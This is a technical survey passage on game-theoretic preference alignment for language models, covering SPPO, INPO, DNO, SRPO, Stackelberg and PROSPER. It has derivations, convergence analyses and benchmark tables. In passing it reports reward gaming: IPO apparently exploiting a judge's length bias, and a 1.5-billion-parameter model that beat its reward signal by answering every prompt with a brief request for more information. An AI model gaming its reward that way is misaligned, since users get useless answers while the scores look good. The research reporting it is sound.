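*Towards General Preference Alignment* applies INPO's step to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is intractable, so the method works with the whole sequence of denoising steps. In training, it picks one step at random and uses noise-prediction errors in place of log-probabilities. The paper also replaces INPO's squared loss with −log σ(βh_t), where β is a scale factor, and presents this as a tractable surrogate. As with DNO-Prct, the loss rewards the right direction but doesn't fix the size of the step. The paper reports better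 results than earlier preference methods when training the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Must it estimate win rates? | Loss | Models in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 5, of which it trains on 2 | Yes | Squared, one target per response | policy, π_t |
| INPO | 2 in theory, 8 in the experiments | No | Squared, on pair differences | policy, π_t, π_ref |
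| DNO, as analysed | Pairs from any source | Yes | Cross-entropy with soft targets | policy, π_t |
| DNO-Prct | 5 plus one from the teacher | No, rubric scores replace them | DPO | policy, π_t |
| ENPO | Pairs that include an explorer's response | Yes | Squared, on pair differences, plus a likelihood term | policy, π_t, π_ref, and an explorer for sampling |
| INPO for diffusion | 2 | No | Logistic, on pair differences | policy, π_t, π_ref |

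These losses update only the policy. Each round's responses exist before training begins, so a developer can compute the frozen models' log-probabilities once and then unload those models to save memory. Tsai and colleagues instead saved memory by training small add-on matrices (adapters) over frozen weights. Switching the adapters off restored π_t, so both models shared one set of weights.

### The results of 2024

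The main experiments date from 2024, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. They all use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. Its length-controlled win rate statistically corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. SPPO and INPO each ran for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts in total.

| Method and starting model | Source of preferences | Score before | Score after | Iterative DPO in the same study |
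|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters | 17.1% | 28.5% | 22.3% |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 22.9% | 38.8% | – |
| INPO, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Preference model with 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 42.6% | 28.5% |
| INPO, the same model | Bradley–Terry reward model | 16.0% | 37.6% | 28.3% |

In the same comparison, SPPO reached 32.8% with INPO's preference model. Rosset and colleagues reported 33% for DNO with a 7-billion-parameter model after six rounds on about ten times as many prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo as both teacher and annotator.

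Most of INPO's lead over iterative DPO doesn't depend on intransitive preferences. INPO led by 14.1 points with labels from the preference model, and still led by 9.3 points with labels from a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't produce cycles. In the preprint's slightly different runs, removing π_ref from the step lowered INPO's score from 41.5% to 37.5% with the preference model and from 37.5% to 34.3% with the reward model.

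Whether SPPO beats iterative IPO depends on the judge. SPPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, where IPO's third round scored 20.1%, but IPO won when PairRM compared the final models directly. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited a preference for length in PairRM, since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's averaged 2,163. But PairRM's preferences were the payoffs of the game both methods were trained to play, so by that measure IPO played it better.

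The convergence theorem for the average policy also doesn't explain these gains, because three rounds are far too few for its bound to be informative. With the best step size, Hedge guarantees that the average policy's exploitability after T rounds is at most √( D / 2T ), where D is log( 1/π₁(y) ) for the least likely response an opponent might use. For a long answer D can easily reach 100, which makes the bound about 4 after three rounds, although exploitability can never exceed one half. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take 20,000 rounds.

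### An independent test of direct Nash optimisation

Tsai and colleagues published what is, to their knowledge, the first independent re-implementation of DNO-Prct. They ran it in the second half of 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, with about 64,000 prompts split over three rounds. In each round, the policy gave five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o added a sixth and scored all six from 0 to 6. An answer had to score at least 5 to count as preferred. The rejected answer had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if GPT-4o wrote it, because models tend to overrate their own answers. A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

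The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers, DPO on a stored dataset, SPPO and online DPO. GPT-4o judged every model on the AlpacaEval prompts, with its own answers as the opponent. The Llama results were:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 33.7% | 35.5% | 2,417 |
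| DPO on stored data | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Online DPO | 29.9% | 32.6% | 2,076 |
| SPPO | 31.3% | 34.2% | 2,241 |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

Mistral's length-controlled score rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers grew to more than five times their original length. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, the Llama model also improved in every round, but Mistral's scores fell slightly after the second round.

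GPT-4o was the teacher, annotator, opponent and judge, so some of the gain may come from answers that resemble GPT-4o's rather than from better answers. Replacing the annotator with an open-weight model from the student's own family preserved 62% of the length-controlled gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues can't tell whether the rest of the gain came from GPT-4o's better ratings or from the judge's bias toward its own style.

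Whether the game-theoretic part helped is harder to establish. Online DPO would be the natural control, since it also trains on the policy's own samples but without the teacher's answers or the earlier pairs. It finished below the starting model, as SPPO did, and Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion about either method because they tuned only the learning rate. That leaves the ablations, which they ran on Llama in a separate configuration:

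| Version of DNO-Prct | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| One sample plus the teacher's answer | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

In the second row, the run used one sample per prompt, so every pair compared the policy's answer with the teacher's and the policy never played itself. That run did as well as the full procedure on the length-controlled measure, with 6,733 pairs instead of 68,524. The version without teacher answers, which is the closest to pure self-play, lost about 7 points. Both results suggest that the teacher contributed more than self-play did.

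The evidence for this is thin because each row is a single run. The raw win rates differ by at most 3.4 points, so the differences come almost entirely from the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues did not validate for answers this long. The last row also started from a different model. Compared with a matched run, dropping the earlier pairs lowered the length-controlled win rate by 9.9 points and the raw win rate by 3.5. Implementation matters about as much as any component. Another set of runs, with the same margin but different scripts and a cap on training steps, scored only 37.7%. In those runs, varying the required score gap from one to five points changed the result by at most 2.4 points.

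Tsai and colleagues did not test intransitive preferences, and they never evaluated the average of the policies, which is what the theorem covers. They propose a control that trains once with DPO on the first round's pairs, using the same number of updates, which would show what repeated sampling from the policy adds. Testing the game itself would also require judgments that can cycle, which a rubric score can't provide.

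## Solving for the opponent in closed form

Self-play uses a copy of the learner as the opponent. A developer can instead use the exponential best-response formula to work out how an opponent would reply, and write that reply into the learner's objective. The formula contains the normaliser Z, which each method must cancel or estimate. The methods below also change the game, which alters the solution as well as the training. In some, the opponent sees the learner's response before replying. In another, the opponent picks the criterion on which the rater compares the two responses.

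### A generator and a reviser

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, give the two players different jobs. The generator π answers the prompt with a draft y. The reviser ρ(y′ | y) reads the draft and writes a replacement y′. The reviser tries to beat the draft, and the generator tries to write drafts that are hard to beat:

min_π max_ρ Σ_y π(y) [ Σ_y′ ρ(y′ | y) P(y′ beats y) − τ KL( ρ(· | y) ‖ ρ_ref(· | y) ) ] + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

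The bracketed term is the reviser's payoff on one draft, which is its win rate minus a penalty for deviating from its own reference, ρ_ref. The last term penalizes the generator in the same way.

The reviser faces a separate problem for each draft, and in each one its opponent is a single known response. The best-response formula gives

ρ*(y′ | y) = ρ_ref(y′ | y) exp( P(y′ beats y) / τ ) / Z(y), where Z(y) = Σ_y′ ρ_ref(y′ | y) exp( P(y′ beats y) / τ ).

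The generator's policy doesn't appear in this solution, so the opponent's best reply to a given draft stays the same no matter how often the generator writes that draft. In the symmetric game, by contrast, the opponent's best response changes whenever π changes.

With ρ* in place, the bracket equals τ log Z(y), and the generator's problem becomes

min_π τ Σ_y π(y) log Z(y) + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with solution π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) / Z(y).

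Z(y) is large when y has strong rivals, so the generator avoids drafts that are easy to improve. In the three-response example, with τ = 0.1 and uniform references, the solution is

| Draft | Reviser answers A | Reviser answers B | Reviser answers C | Generator's probability of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.879 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.65 |

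The reviser leaves A unchanged 11.9% of the time, B 1.8% and C 25.9%. The generator's probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to these rates, because Z(y) also determines how often the reviser repeats its draft.

### Two squared losses

Write ℓ(y) for the generator's log-ratio, log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), and s(y′ | y) for the reviser's, log( ρ(y′ | y) / ρ_ref(y′ | y) ). Taking the logarithm of the reviser's solution gives

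P(y′ beats y) = τ s(y′ | y) + τ log Z(y).

Choi and colleagues remove Z(y) in two ways. The first uses the fact that a response ties with itself. Setting y′ = y gives 1/2 = τ s(y | y) + τ log Z(y), and subtracting this leaves

P(y′ beats y) − 1/2 = τ( s(y′ | y) − s(y | y) ).

The second uses the generator's solution, which says that log Z(y) equals −ℓ(y) plus a constant. Substitute this, write the same equation with y and y′ exchanged, and subtract:

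P(y′ beats y) − 1/2 = (τ/2)( s(y′ | y) − s(y | y′) + ℓ(y′) − ℓ(y) ).

This preference identity is central to SRPO. It plays the role that σ(τh) plays in DPO, but it holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones. The paper has the generator's two log-ratios in the wrong order in both the identity and the expected loss built on it, but in the right order in the loss that its algorithm minimises on recorded comparisons.

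Each identity becomes a loss by squaring the difference between its two sides and averaging over pairs from the data. The reviser loss uses the first identity and the joint loss uses the second. On a recorded comparison, the joint loss is

( τ[ s(y_w | y_l) − s(y_l | y_w) + ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) ] − 1 )².

SRPO minimises (1 − α) times the joint loss plus α times the reviser loss. IPO could replace win rates with single labels only because its pairs were drawn independently. SRPO doesn't need this condition because its target for each pair is that pair's own preference probability, which is the label's mean.

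One network can serve as both players. It acts as the reviser when its prompt includes the draft. In the summarisation experiments, the two prompts differ mainly in a field labelled "example summary", which holds the text to improve. Sharing weights saves memory but not computation. Each comparison requires six log-probabilities from the policy and six from the frozen reference, whereas IPO requires two from each.

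### Counting the equations

Theorem 1 of the paper states that minimising the combined loss solves the game for any α from 0 to 1, but counting equations shows that it doesn't at α = 0 or α = 1.

Suppose there are n responses, each with its own adjustable probability. The reviser has n distributions with n − 1 free numbers in each, and the generator has n − 1 more. The joint loss gives only one equation for each unordered pair of responses, because exchanging y and y′ gives the same equation again. With three responses, there are eight unknowns and three equations, which are too few to determine them.

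The joint loss alone doesn't restrict the generator, because any generator that gives every response some probability can reach a loss of exactly zero with a suitable reviser. One such reviser repeats its draft almost every time and makes rare changes, with probabilities chosen so that the ratio of ρ(y′ | y) to ρ(y | y′) satisfies the equation for each pair. The probability of repeating a draft doesn't enter the joint loss, so it can take whatever value makes the reviser's probabilities sum to one.

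The reviser loss has the opposite problem. It gives one equation for each of the six ordered pairs, and these determine the reviser's six unknowns, but the loss doesn't involve the generator.

When α is strictly between 0 and 1, both losses can reach zero together, so both are zero at the minimum. The reviser loss then determines the reviser, and the joint loss determines the differences between the generator's log-ratios. The theorem therefore holds for these values of α, as long as the data include every pair.

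The same count explains why SRPO's solution doesn't depend on μ. IPO has only one log-ratio per response, so it can't match every margin in a cycle, and the frequencies in the data determine how the error is spread across pairs. The reviser has a separate log-ratio for each pair, so it can bring every error to zero however the loss weights the pairs. This argument assumes a perfect fit. If a neural network can't fit every pair, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the solution depends on μ, as it does in IPO.

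### Why seeing the response changes the solution

As τ approaches zero, τ log Z(y) approaches the win rate of the strongest rival to y, so SRPO's generator picks the response whose strongest rival beats it least often. Voting theorists call this the minimax or Simpson–Kramer rule, and it selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The generator is not a Nash policy. In the three-response example, it always answers C, like the first player in the earlier game where the second player could see the response.

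An opponent that conditions only on the learner's policy gains nothing by moving second, because the learner can randomise. The reviser instead conditions on the generator's actual response, so only the KL penalty gives the generator an incentive to randomise.

At τ = 0.1, always answering C beats SRPO's generator (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) 55.6% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the regularised Nash policy. Revision tends to move an answer one step round the cycle, so the revised answer beats its draft about 61% of the time, counting a repeated draft as half a win. But the revised answers are easier to beat than the drafts. They are A 10% of the time, B 46% and C 43%, and always answering A beats that mixture 60% of the time.

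### Tests of SRPO

Choi and colleagues illustrate the independence from μ with three responses, here called F, G and H. They drew 10,000 pairs from a data policy that gives each response equally often, and another 10,000 from one that gives G 70% of the time and F and H 15% each.

| | against F | against G | against H | Average win rate, even data | Average win rate, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
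| F | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.597 | 0.813 |
| G | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.389 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.705 |

On the even data, SRPO, IPO and DPO all favoured H. On the skewed data, IPO and DPO switched to F, which almost always beats G, while SRPO still favoured H.

These preferences contain no cycle, because H beats both F and G. The test therefore shows what happens when a weak response dominates the data, not how SRPO handles intransitivity. The penalty was also heavy, at τ = 1. This makes log Z(y) close to the average win rate of reference revisions over y, divided by τ, so SRPO behaves like IPO with ρ_ref as the opponent instead of μ. The exact SRPO policy for F, G and H is (0.36, 0.26, 0.39), almost the same as IPO's policy on even data. If the reviser's reference had favoured G as strongly as the skewed data did, SRPO would have preferred F too.

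The test also used α = 0, where the loss doesn't determine the generator, so the outcome must have depended on the starting point and the optimiser. To first order, plain gradient descent from a uniform start ends with log-ratios proportional to the average win rates under even data, whatever the skew, which would put H first in both runs. The experiment used Adam instead, so this explanation is only approximate.

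For the language experiments, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset). GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 1,024 test prompts. SRPO with four revisions did best, by a modest margin. On XSum, a set of news articles that none of the models had trained on, SRPO reached a 90% win rate after five revisions, 15 points above DPO. The IPO and DPO models did no better when asked to revise their own summaries.

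The XSum result barely tests the theory, because independence from μ concerns which responses the data contain for a given prompt, and moving from Reddit to news changes the prompts. The baselines also were not trained to revise. In one of the paper's XSum examples, the article is about graves in Torfaen, Wales, but the IPO and DPO summaries both describe the same unrelated court case. Two models are unlikely to invent the same story, so someone may have matched outputs to the wrong article. If that also happened in the scored data, it would have exaggerated SRPO's lead.

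The equation count helps explain the results of varying α. The joint loss alone fell short of the best performance. The reviser loss alone came close, presumably because the generator and reviser share weights, so the generator improves even though this loss never trains it directly. Combining the two losses helped somewhat, mostly on XSum.

A later experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, trained on 64,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The test was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. After one revision, SRPO beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 56% of the time, and further revision made every model worse. In direct comparisons, SRPO's results were:

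| Opponent | Neither model revises | Both revise once |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| RPO, a variant of DPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO, another variant | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about two points, so SRPO's unrevised answers were not clearly better than IPO's. Most of SRPO's advantage came from learning to revise.

### The same game with a leader and a follower

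*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) poses nearly the same problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower responds. The leader corresponds to SRPO's generator and the follower to its reviser. Each has its own penalty, τ_L and τ_F. When the penalties are equal, the objective is one minus SRPO's and the minimum and maximum are swapped, so the two games are identical. The paper doesn't cite SRPO.

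The exact solution for the generator is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) Z(y)^(−τ_F/τ_L), where Z(y) is computed with τ_F. The published proof gives a slightly different formula because it includes the generator's win rate against the reviser but omits the reviser's KL penalty, which is part of the objective. At τ = 0.1, this changes the generator in the running example from (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) to (0.24, 0.03, 0.73). The solution is unique either way.

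Pásztor and colleagues compare the sequential game with the Nash policy using three groups of raters, who rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. With no penalties, the generator always gives the favourite of the largest group, while the Nash policy can favour a different answer. Suppose the groups make up 45%, 20% and 35% of raters. The generator always answers A, because A loses to its strongest rival, C, only 55% of the time, and B and C each lose to their strongest rivals more often. The Nash policy answers A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%.

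They argue that the reviser is most useful when the same user can keep asking for another answer. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the user likes A best. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A 56% of the time, and three include it 70% of the time. If the generator chooses uniformly among the three answers, one revision raises the chance that the user has seen A to 67%, and a second raises it to 100% because the reviser has then covered the whole cycle.

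StackelbergGDA trains both roles by policy gradient instead of using the closed-form solution. It weights the reviser's loss more heavily, usually five times as much as the generator's, so that the reviser adapts faster. One network again serves as both generator and reviser, and the reviser's prompt ends with "Improve the previous answer!" Unlike SRPO, the method needs fresh responses and a preference model throughout training.

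The main experiments trained models from the Qwen2.5 family. The preference function was built to allow disagreement: five reward models each scored one attribute, and P(y beats y′) was the share of attributes on which y scored at least as well. Among 20 responses to each prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. The same function then judged the trained models:

| Starting model | Generator against Nash-MD-PG | Reviser against Nash-MD-PG | Reviser against its own generator |
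|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The sequential method had a clear lead only with the smallest model. With the two larger models, it needed two generations to match one generation from Nash-MD-PG. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter generator was still improving when training stopped and that a lower reviser weight might help the generator.

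A high score didn't guarantee a useful model. Two of the five attributes rewarded short and simple answers. With equal weights on the two roles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting point 85% of the time by responding to every prompt with a brief request for more information.

The reviser learned a skill that transfers. On the smallest scale, it improved Nash-MD-PG's answers 60% of the time, while Nash-MD-PG's own revisions won 49%. In a larger run with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, revised answers appealed more to the judge but followed instructions less reliably. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 8.8% for the starting model, 35.0% for the generator and 44.6% for the reviser. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, the starting model scored 67.5%, the generator 71.7% and the reviser 61.9%.

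### An opponent that chooses the criterion

A rater's single verdict may combine several criteria, each with its own cycles. PROSPER, which Zhang and colleagues propose in their work on the sources of cyclic verdicts, keeps the criteria separate. Let P_k(y beats y′) be the probability that y is preferred to y′ on criterion k. The goal is to learn a policy that performs well against any opponent on whichever criterion is worst for the policy.

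Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not hold for this game, even though the opponent never sees the learner's response. Suppose response A always beats response B on accuracy, and B always beats A on brevity. If the opponent commits to a policy first, the learner can copy it and tie on both criteria, for a win rate of one half. If the learner commits first and answers A with probability p, the opponent can answer A and choose accuracy, which gives the learner a win rate of p/2, or answer B and choose brevity, which gives (1 − p)/2. The learner does best at p = 1/2, where its win rate is only one quarter.

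The theorem requires the payoff to be convex in the opponent's policy, and taking the worst criterion breaks this condition. It also breaks the argument for self-play, because every policy ties with itself on every criterion. Playing against a copy therefore doesn't measure how the policy does against an opponent that picks the criterion to suit its reply.

Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the order, with the learner first, and limit the opponent with a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the value of a policy is

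V(π) = min_k min_π′ [ P_k(π beats π′) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ].

A policy that maximises the average of V over prompts is called a maximum entropy Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied games with several payoffs. No penalty applies to the learner itself.

The method removes the opponent in three steps. First, for a fixed policy and criterion, the opponent's best response is

π′_k(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) exp( P_k(y′ beats π) / τ ).

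Substituting the closed-form opponent leaves −τ log Z_k(π), where Z_k(π) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′) exp( −P_k(π beats y′) / τ ). This normaliser is an average over the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from that policy and doesn't need to cancel it.

The objective is concave in the opponent's weights on the criteria, so it reaches its minimum when all the weight is on a single criterion. To find that criterion for each prompt, the developer estimates −τ log Z_k(π) for every criterion k and picks the one with the smallest value.

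Only the learner remains. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(z) is g(z) = P_k(z beats π′_k), the win rate of response z against the opponent's best response on the worst criterion. A mirror-descent step raises responses with a high g, and PROSPER fits that step with a squared loss on pairs, much as INPO does:

E[ ( (1/η)( log( π(z) / π_t(z) ) − log( π(z′) / π_t(z′) ) ) − ( g(z) − g(z′) ) )² ],

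with z drawn from the current policy and z′ from the reference. The opponent is never a trained network.

With a single criterion, this game can be compared directly with the others. The table uses the three-response example with a uniform reference.

| Target | What the opponent knows | Policy at τ = 0.1 | Best single response against it | As τ approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Nash policy | The policy | (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) | C, 53.6% | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) |
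| SRPO's generator | The response | (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) | C, 55.6% | Always C |
| PROSPER with one criterion | The policy | (0.24, 0.09, 0.67) | C, 54.0% | (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) |

With only one criterion, the minimax theorem holds, so PROSPER's target approaches the Nash policy as τ falls. As τ grows, the opponent stays closer to the reference policy π_ref, and the target approaches the best reply to π_ref, which is to always answer A.

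The guarantee covers the best policy found during T rounds, not the last one. The best policy's shortfall in V is of order √(1/T) + √(Cε), where ε is the regression error and C is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target policy's probability to the reference policy's. For long answers, C can be very large, since nothing keeps the learner near the reference. The proof also assumes training starts from a uniform policy, while the algorithm starts from π_ref.

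Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on user prompts that each came with a checklist written for that prompt. Qwen3-14B served as the judge and compared responses on each checklist item. They estimated the opponent from just two reference responses per prompt, so in practice the opponent could only shift weight between those two. They also trained only on the pairs with the largest estimated gaps in g, which tends to select pairs whose gaps are overestimated.

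The main baseline, RLCF, combines the checklist scores into one weighted reward. Two reduced versions of PROSPER test its parts: one asks the judge for a single overall verdict, and the other fixes the opponent at π_ref. GPT-5 mini judged the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
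| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, opponent fixed at π_ref | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The RLCF row shows results from a re-implementation. The checkpoint that RLCF's developers released scored 28.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 11 points higher than the re-implementation, so the table overstates PROSPER's lead on that measure.

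For the larger model, using separate criteria instead of one verdict added 5 points on Arena-Hard but did not matter on AlpacaEval. For the 3-billion-parameter model, separate criteria helped on both benchmarks and raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 7.4 to 20.9. The adaptive opponent contributed less. Replacing it with π_ref lowered the larger model's scores by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and the smaller model's by about a point on each. With this fixed opponent, the method no longer solves a game between two policies, but it kept most of the improvement on Arena-Hard.

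## Convergence when preferences form a cycle

When preferences form a cycle, each exact self-play update produces a policy that beats the previous one but is further from the Nash policy. The average of the policies still converges to it. To make the final policy converge too, researchers penalise distance from a reference policy, update that reference policy during training, or estimate the opponent's next policy before each step.

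### Why self-play spirals outward

Write a_t(y) = P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 for the advantage of response y over the current policy. Subtracting one half from every win rate doesn't change the multiplicative-weights step, so

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η a_t(y) ) / E[ exp( η a_t ) ],

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π_t. Let π* be a Nash policy. Taking logarithms and averaging over π* gives

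KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log E[ exp( η a_t ) ] − η( P(π* beats π_t) − 1/2 ).

Suppose π* is interior, meaning that it gives every response positive probability, as in the three-response example. Every response then ties with π*, so π_t also ties with π*, and the last term is zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average advantage is zero because π_t ties with itself, so the remaining term is at least log e⁰ = 0. It equals zero only if every response ties with π_t, in which case π_t is a Nash policy.

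In the example, the advantages against the even mix are 0.067 for A, −0.100 for B and 0.033 for C. One step with η = 1 raises the divergence from 0.1429 to 0.1455.

Reducing the step size η slows the policy's drift away from the solution but does not stop it. Each step increases the divergence from the solution by about η²/2 times the variance of the advantages. Halving η cuts this increase to a quarter, but the policy then needs twice as many steps to travel as far, so the increase over the same distance is only halved. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the divergence stays constant and the policy circles the solution forever.

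When the step size is fixed and the only Nash policy, π*, is interior, the divergence grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, the policy would remain in a region that excludes π* and the edges. Every step in that region increases the divergence by at least a fixed amount, so it could not stay bounded. Some response's probability must therefore approach zero. In the example, any policy that omits a response has an exploitability of at least 1/35 (about 0.029), so the last policy never settles near the solution.

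The proof depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If one response beats all the others, π* always gives that response, the last term in the formula is positive, and the policy converges to π* when the steps are small enough.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on a cycle in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), and every run started at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Exact mirror descent spiralled outward, as did SPPO and iterative IPO, which performs the same step as mirror descent when it has enough samples. Iterative DPO jumped between nearly deterministic policies, because each round put nearly all the probability on one answer and the next round's comparisons favoured the answer that beats it. INPO converged, but to the regularised solution.

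### The average and why developers don't use it

The growth in divergence also explains why the average policy converges. A probability can't exceed 1, so the total of a response's log-probability changes over T steps is at most log( 1/π₁(y) ). Rearranging this gives, for the average policy π̄,

P(y beats π̄) − 1/2 ≤ ( log( 1/π₁(y) ) + G ) / (ηT),

where G is the sum of log E[ exp( η a_t ) ] over all steps. On an interior cycle, G is exactly the amount by which the divergence has grown. It is at most η²/8 per step, so the right side is at most log( 1/π₁(y) )/(ηT) + η/8. A small η and a large T make this as small as desired, even while the last policy moves outward.

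To use the average, the developer has to keep every version of the model. At two bytes per parameter, 18 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 288 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues know of no one who has deployed such an average. A developer could instead train one more network on samples from all the versions, but this would add another training run and its errors.

Munos and colleagues tried the less resource-intensive option of averaging weights, in runs where the opponent was also a moving average of past weights. The averaged weights beat the final weights in 66% of summary comparisons with the slower of two averaging rates, and in 48% with the faster one. Nash-MD-PG at its best setting beat the better of the two averaged models 55% of the time. Averaging weights can help, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

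### How a penalty pulls the last policy in

Let π_τ be the solution of the regularised game. Taking the logarithm of the regularised mirror-descent step and subtracting the fixed-point equation gives

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_τ(y) ) = (1 − ητ) log( π_t(y) / π_τ(y) ) + η( P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_τ) ) + constant.

The first term on the right multiplies the deviation by 1 − ητ. The second term, which comes from the game, sums to zero over responses when weighted by π_t − π_τ, by the same cancellation that proved the solution unique. To first order, it therefore rotates the policy around the solution without changing its distance. The remaining outward drift is of order η², while the first term's inward pull is of order ητ, so the policy moves closer to the solution when η is small enough.

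For the example we can work out how small. Near the solution, a step multiplies the deviation's length by √( (1 − ητ)² + η²ω² ), where ω measures how fast the cycle turns the policy. Steps converge when this is below 1, which requires

η < 2τ / (τ² + ω²).

In the example, ω is about 0.12 at τ = 0.1, so η must be below about 8 for training to converge. A full best response corresponds to η = 10, which is why repeated best responses never converged. At τ = 0.01, the limit on η falls to about 1.7. A weaker penalty requires smaller steps, and the penalty also has less pull in each step.

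Nash-MD plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and its guarantee applies to the last policy. Munos and colleagues prove that each step satisfies

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_t τ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η_t².

With a constant step size, this bound levels off at 2η/τ. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), it gives

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The constant doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference. This matters for language models, where that probability is tiny. The known rate for a closely related method does depend on that probability. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a separately adjustable probability for every response. The bound is loose at practical settings. At τ = 0.008, the value chosen for the summarisation models, it doesn't fall to 0.1 until about 1.25 million steps.

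Training converges to π_τ, which solves a modified game, so another policy can still beat it in the original one. Lowering τ makes π_τ harder to beat but slows training. Liu and colleagues estimate that reaching an exploitability of order ε in the original game this way takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL keeps τ fixed and moves the reference instead. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. If π_k is the reference in round k, the next policy satisfies

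π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp( P(y beats π_{k+1}) / τ ).

This is a multiplicative-weights step with η = 1/τ, except that the opponent is the new policy rather than the old one. That change reverses the drift. Let Z be the normaliser when the exponent uses advantages instead of win rates. Averaging the logarithm of the update over π_{k+1} gives KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) = −log Z, because π_{k+1} ties with itself. Averaging over π* instead, and using the fact that π* wins at least half the time against any policy, gives

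KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k).

Every round brings the policy closer to π* by at least the distance it moved, whatever the value of τ. Exact rounds at τ = 0.1 from a uniform start give the following in the example:

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | KL divergence from the Nash policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| 1 | (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) | 0.061 | 0.036 |
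| 2 | (0.18, 0.19, 0.63) | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.23, 0.65) | 0.014 | 0.017 |

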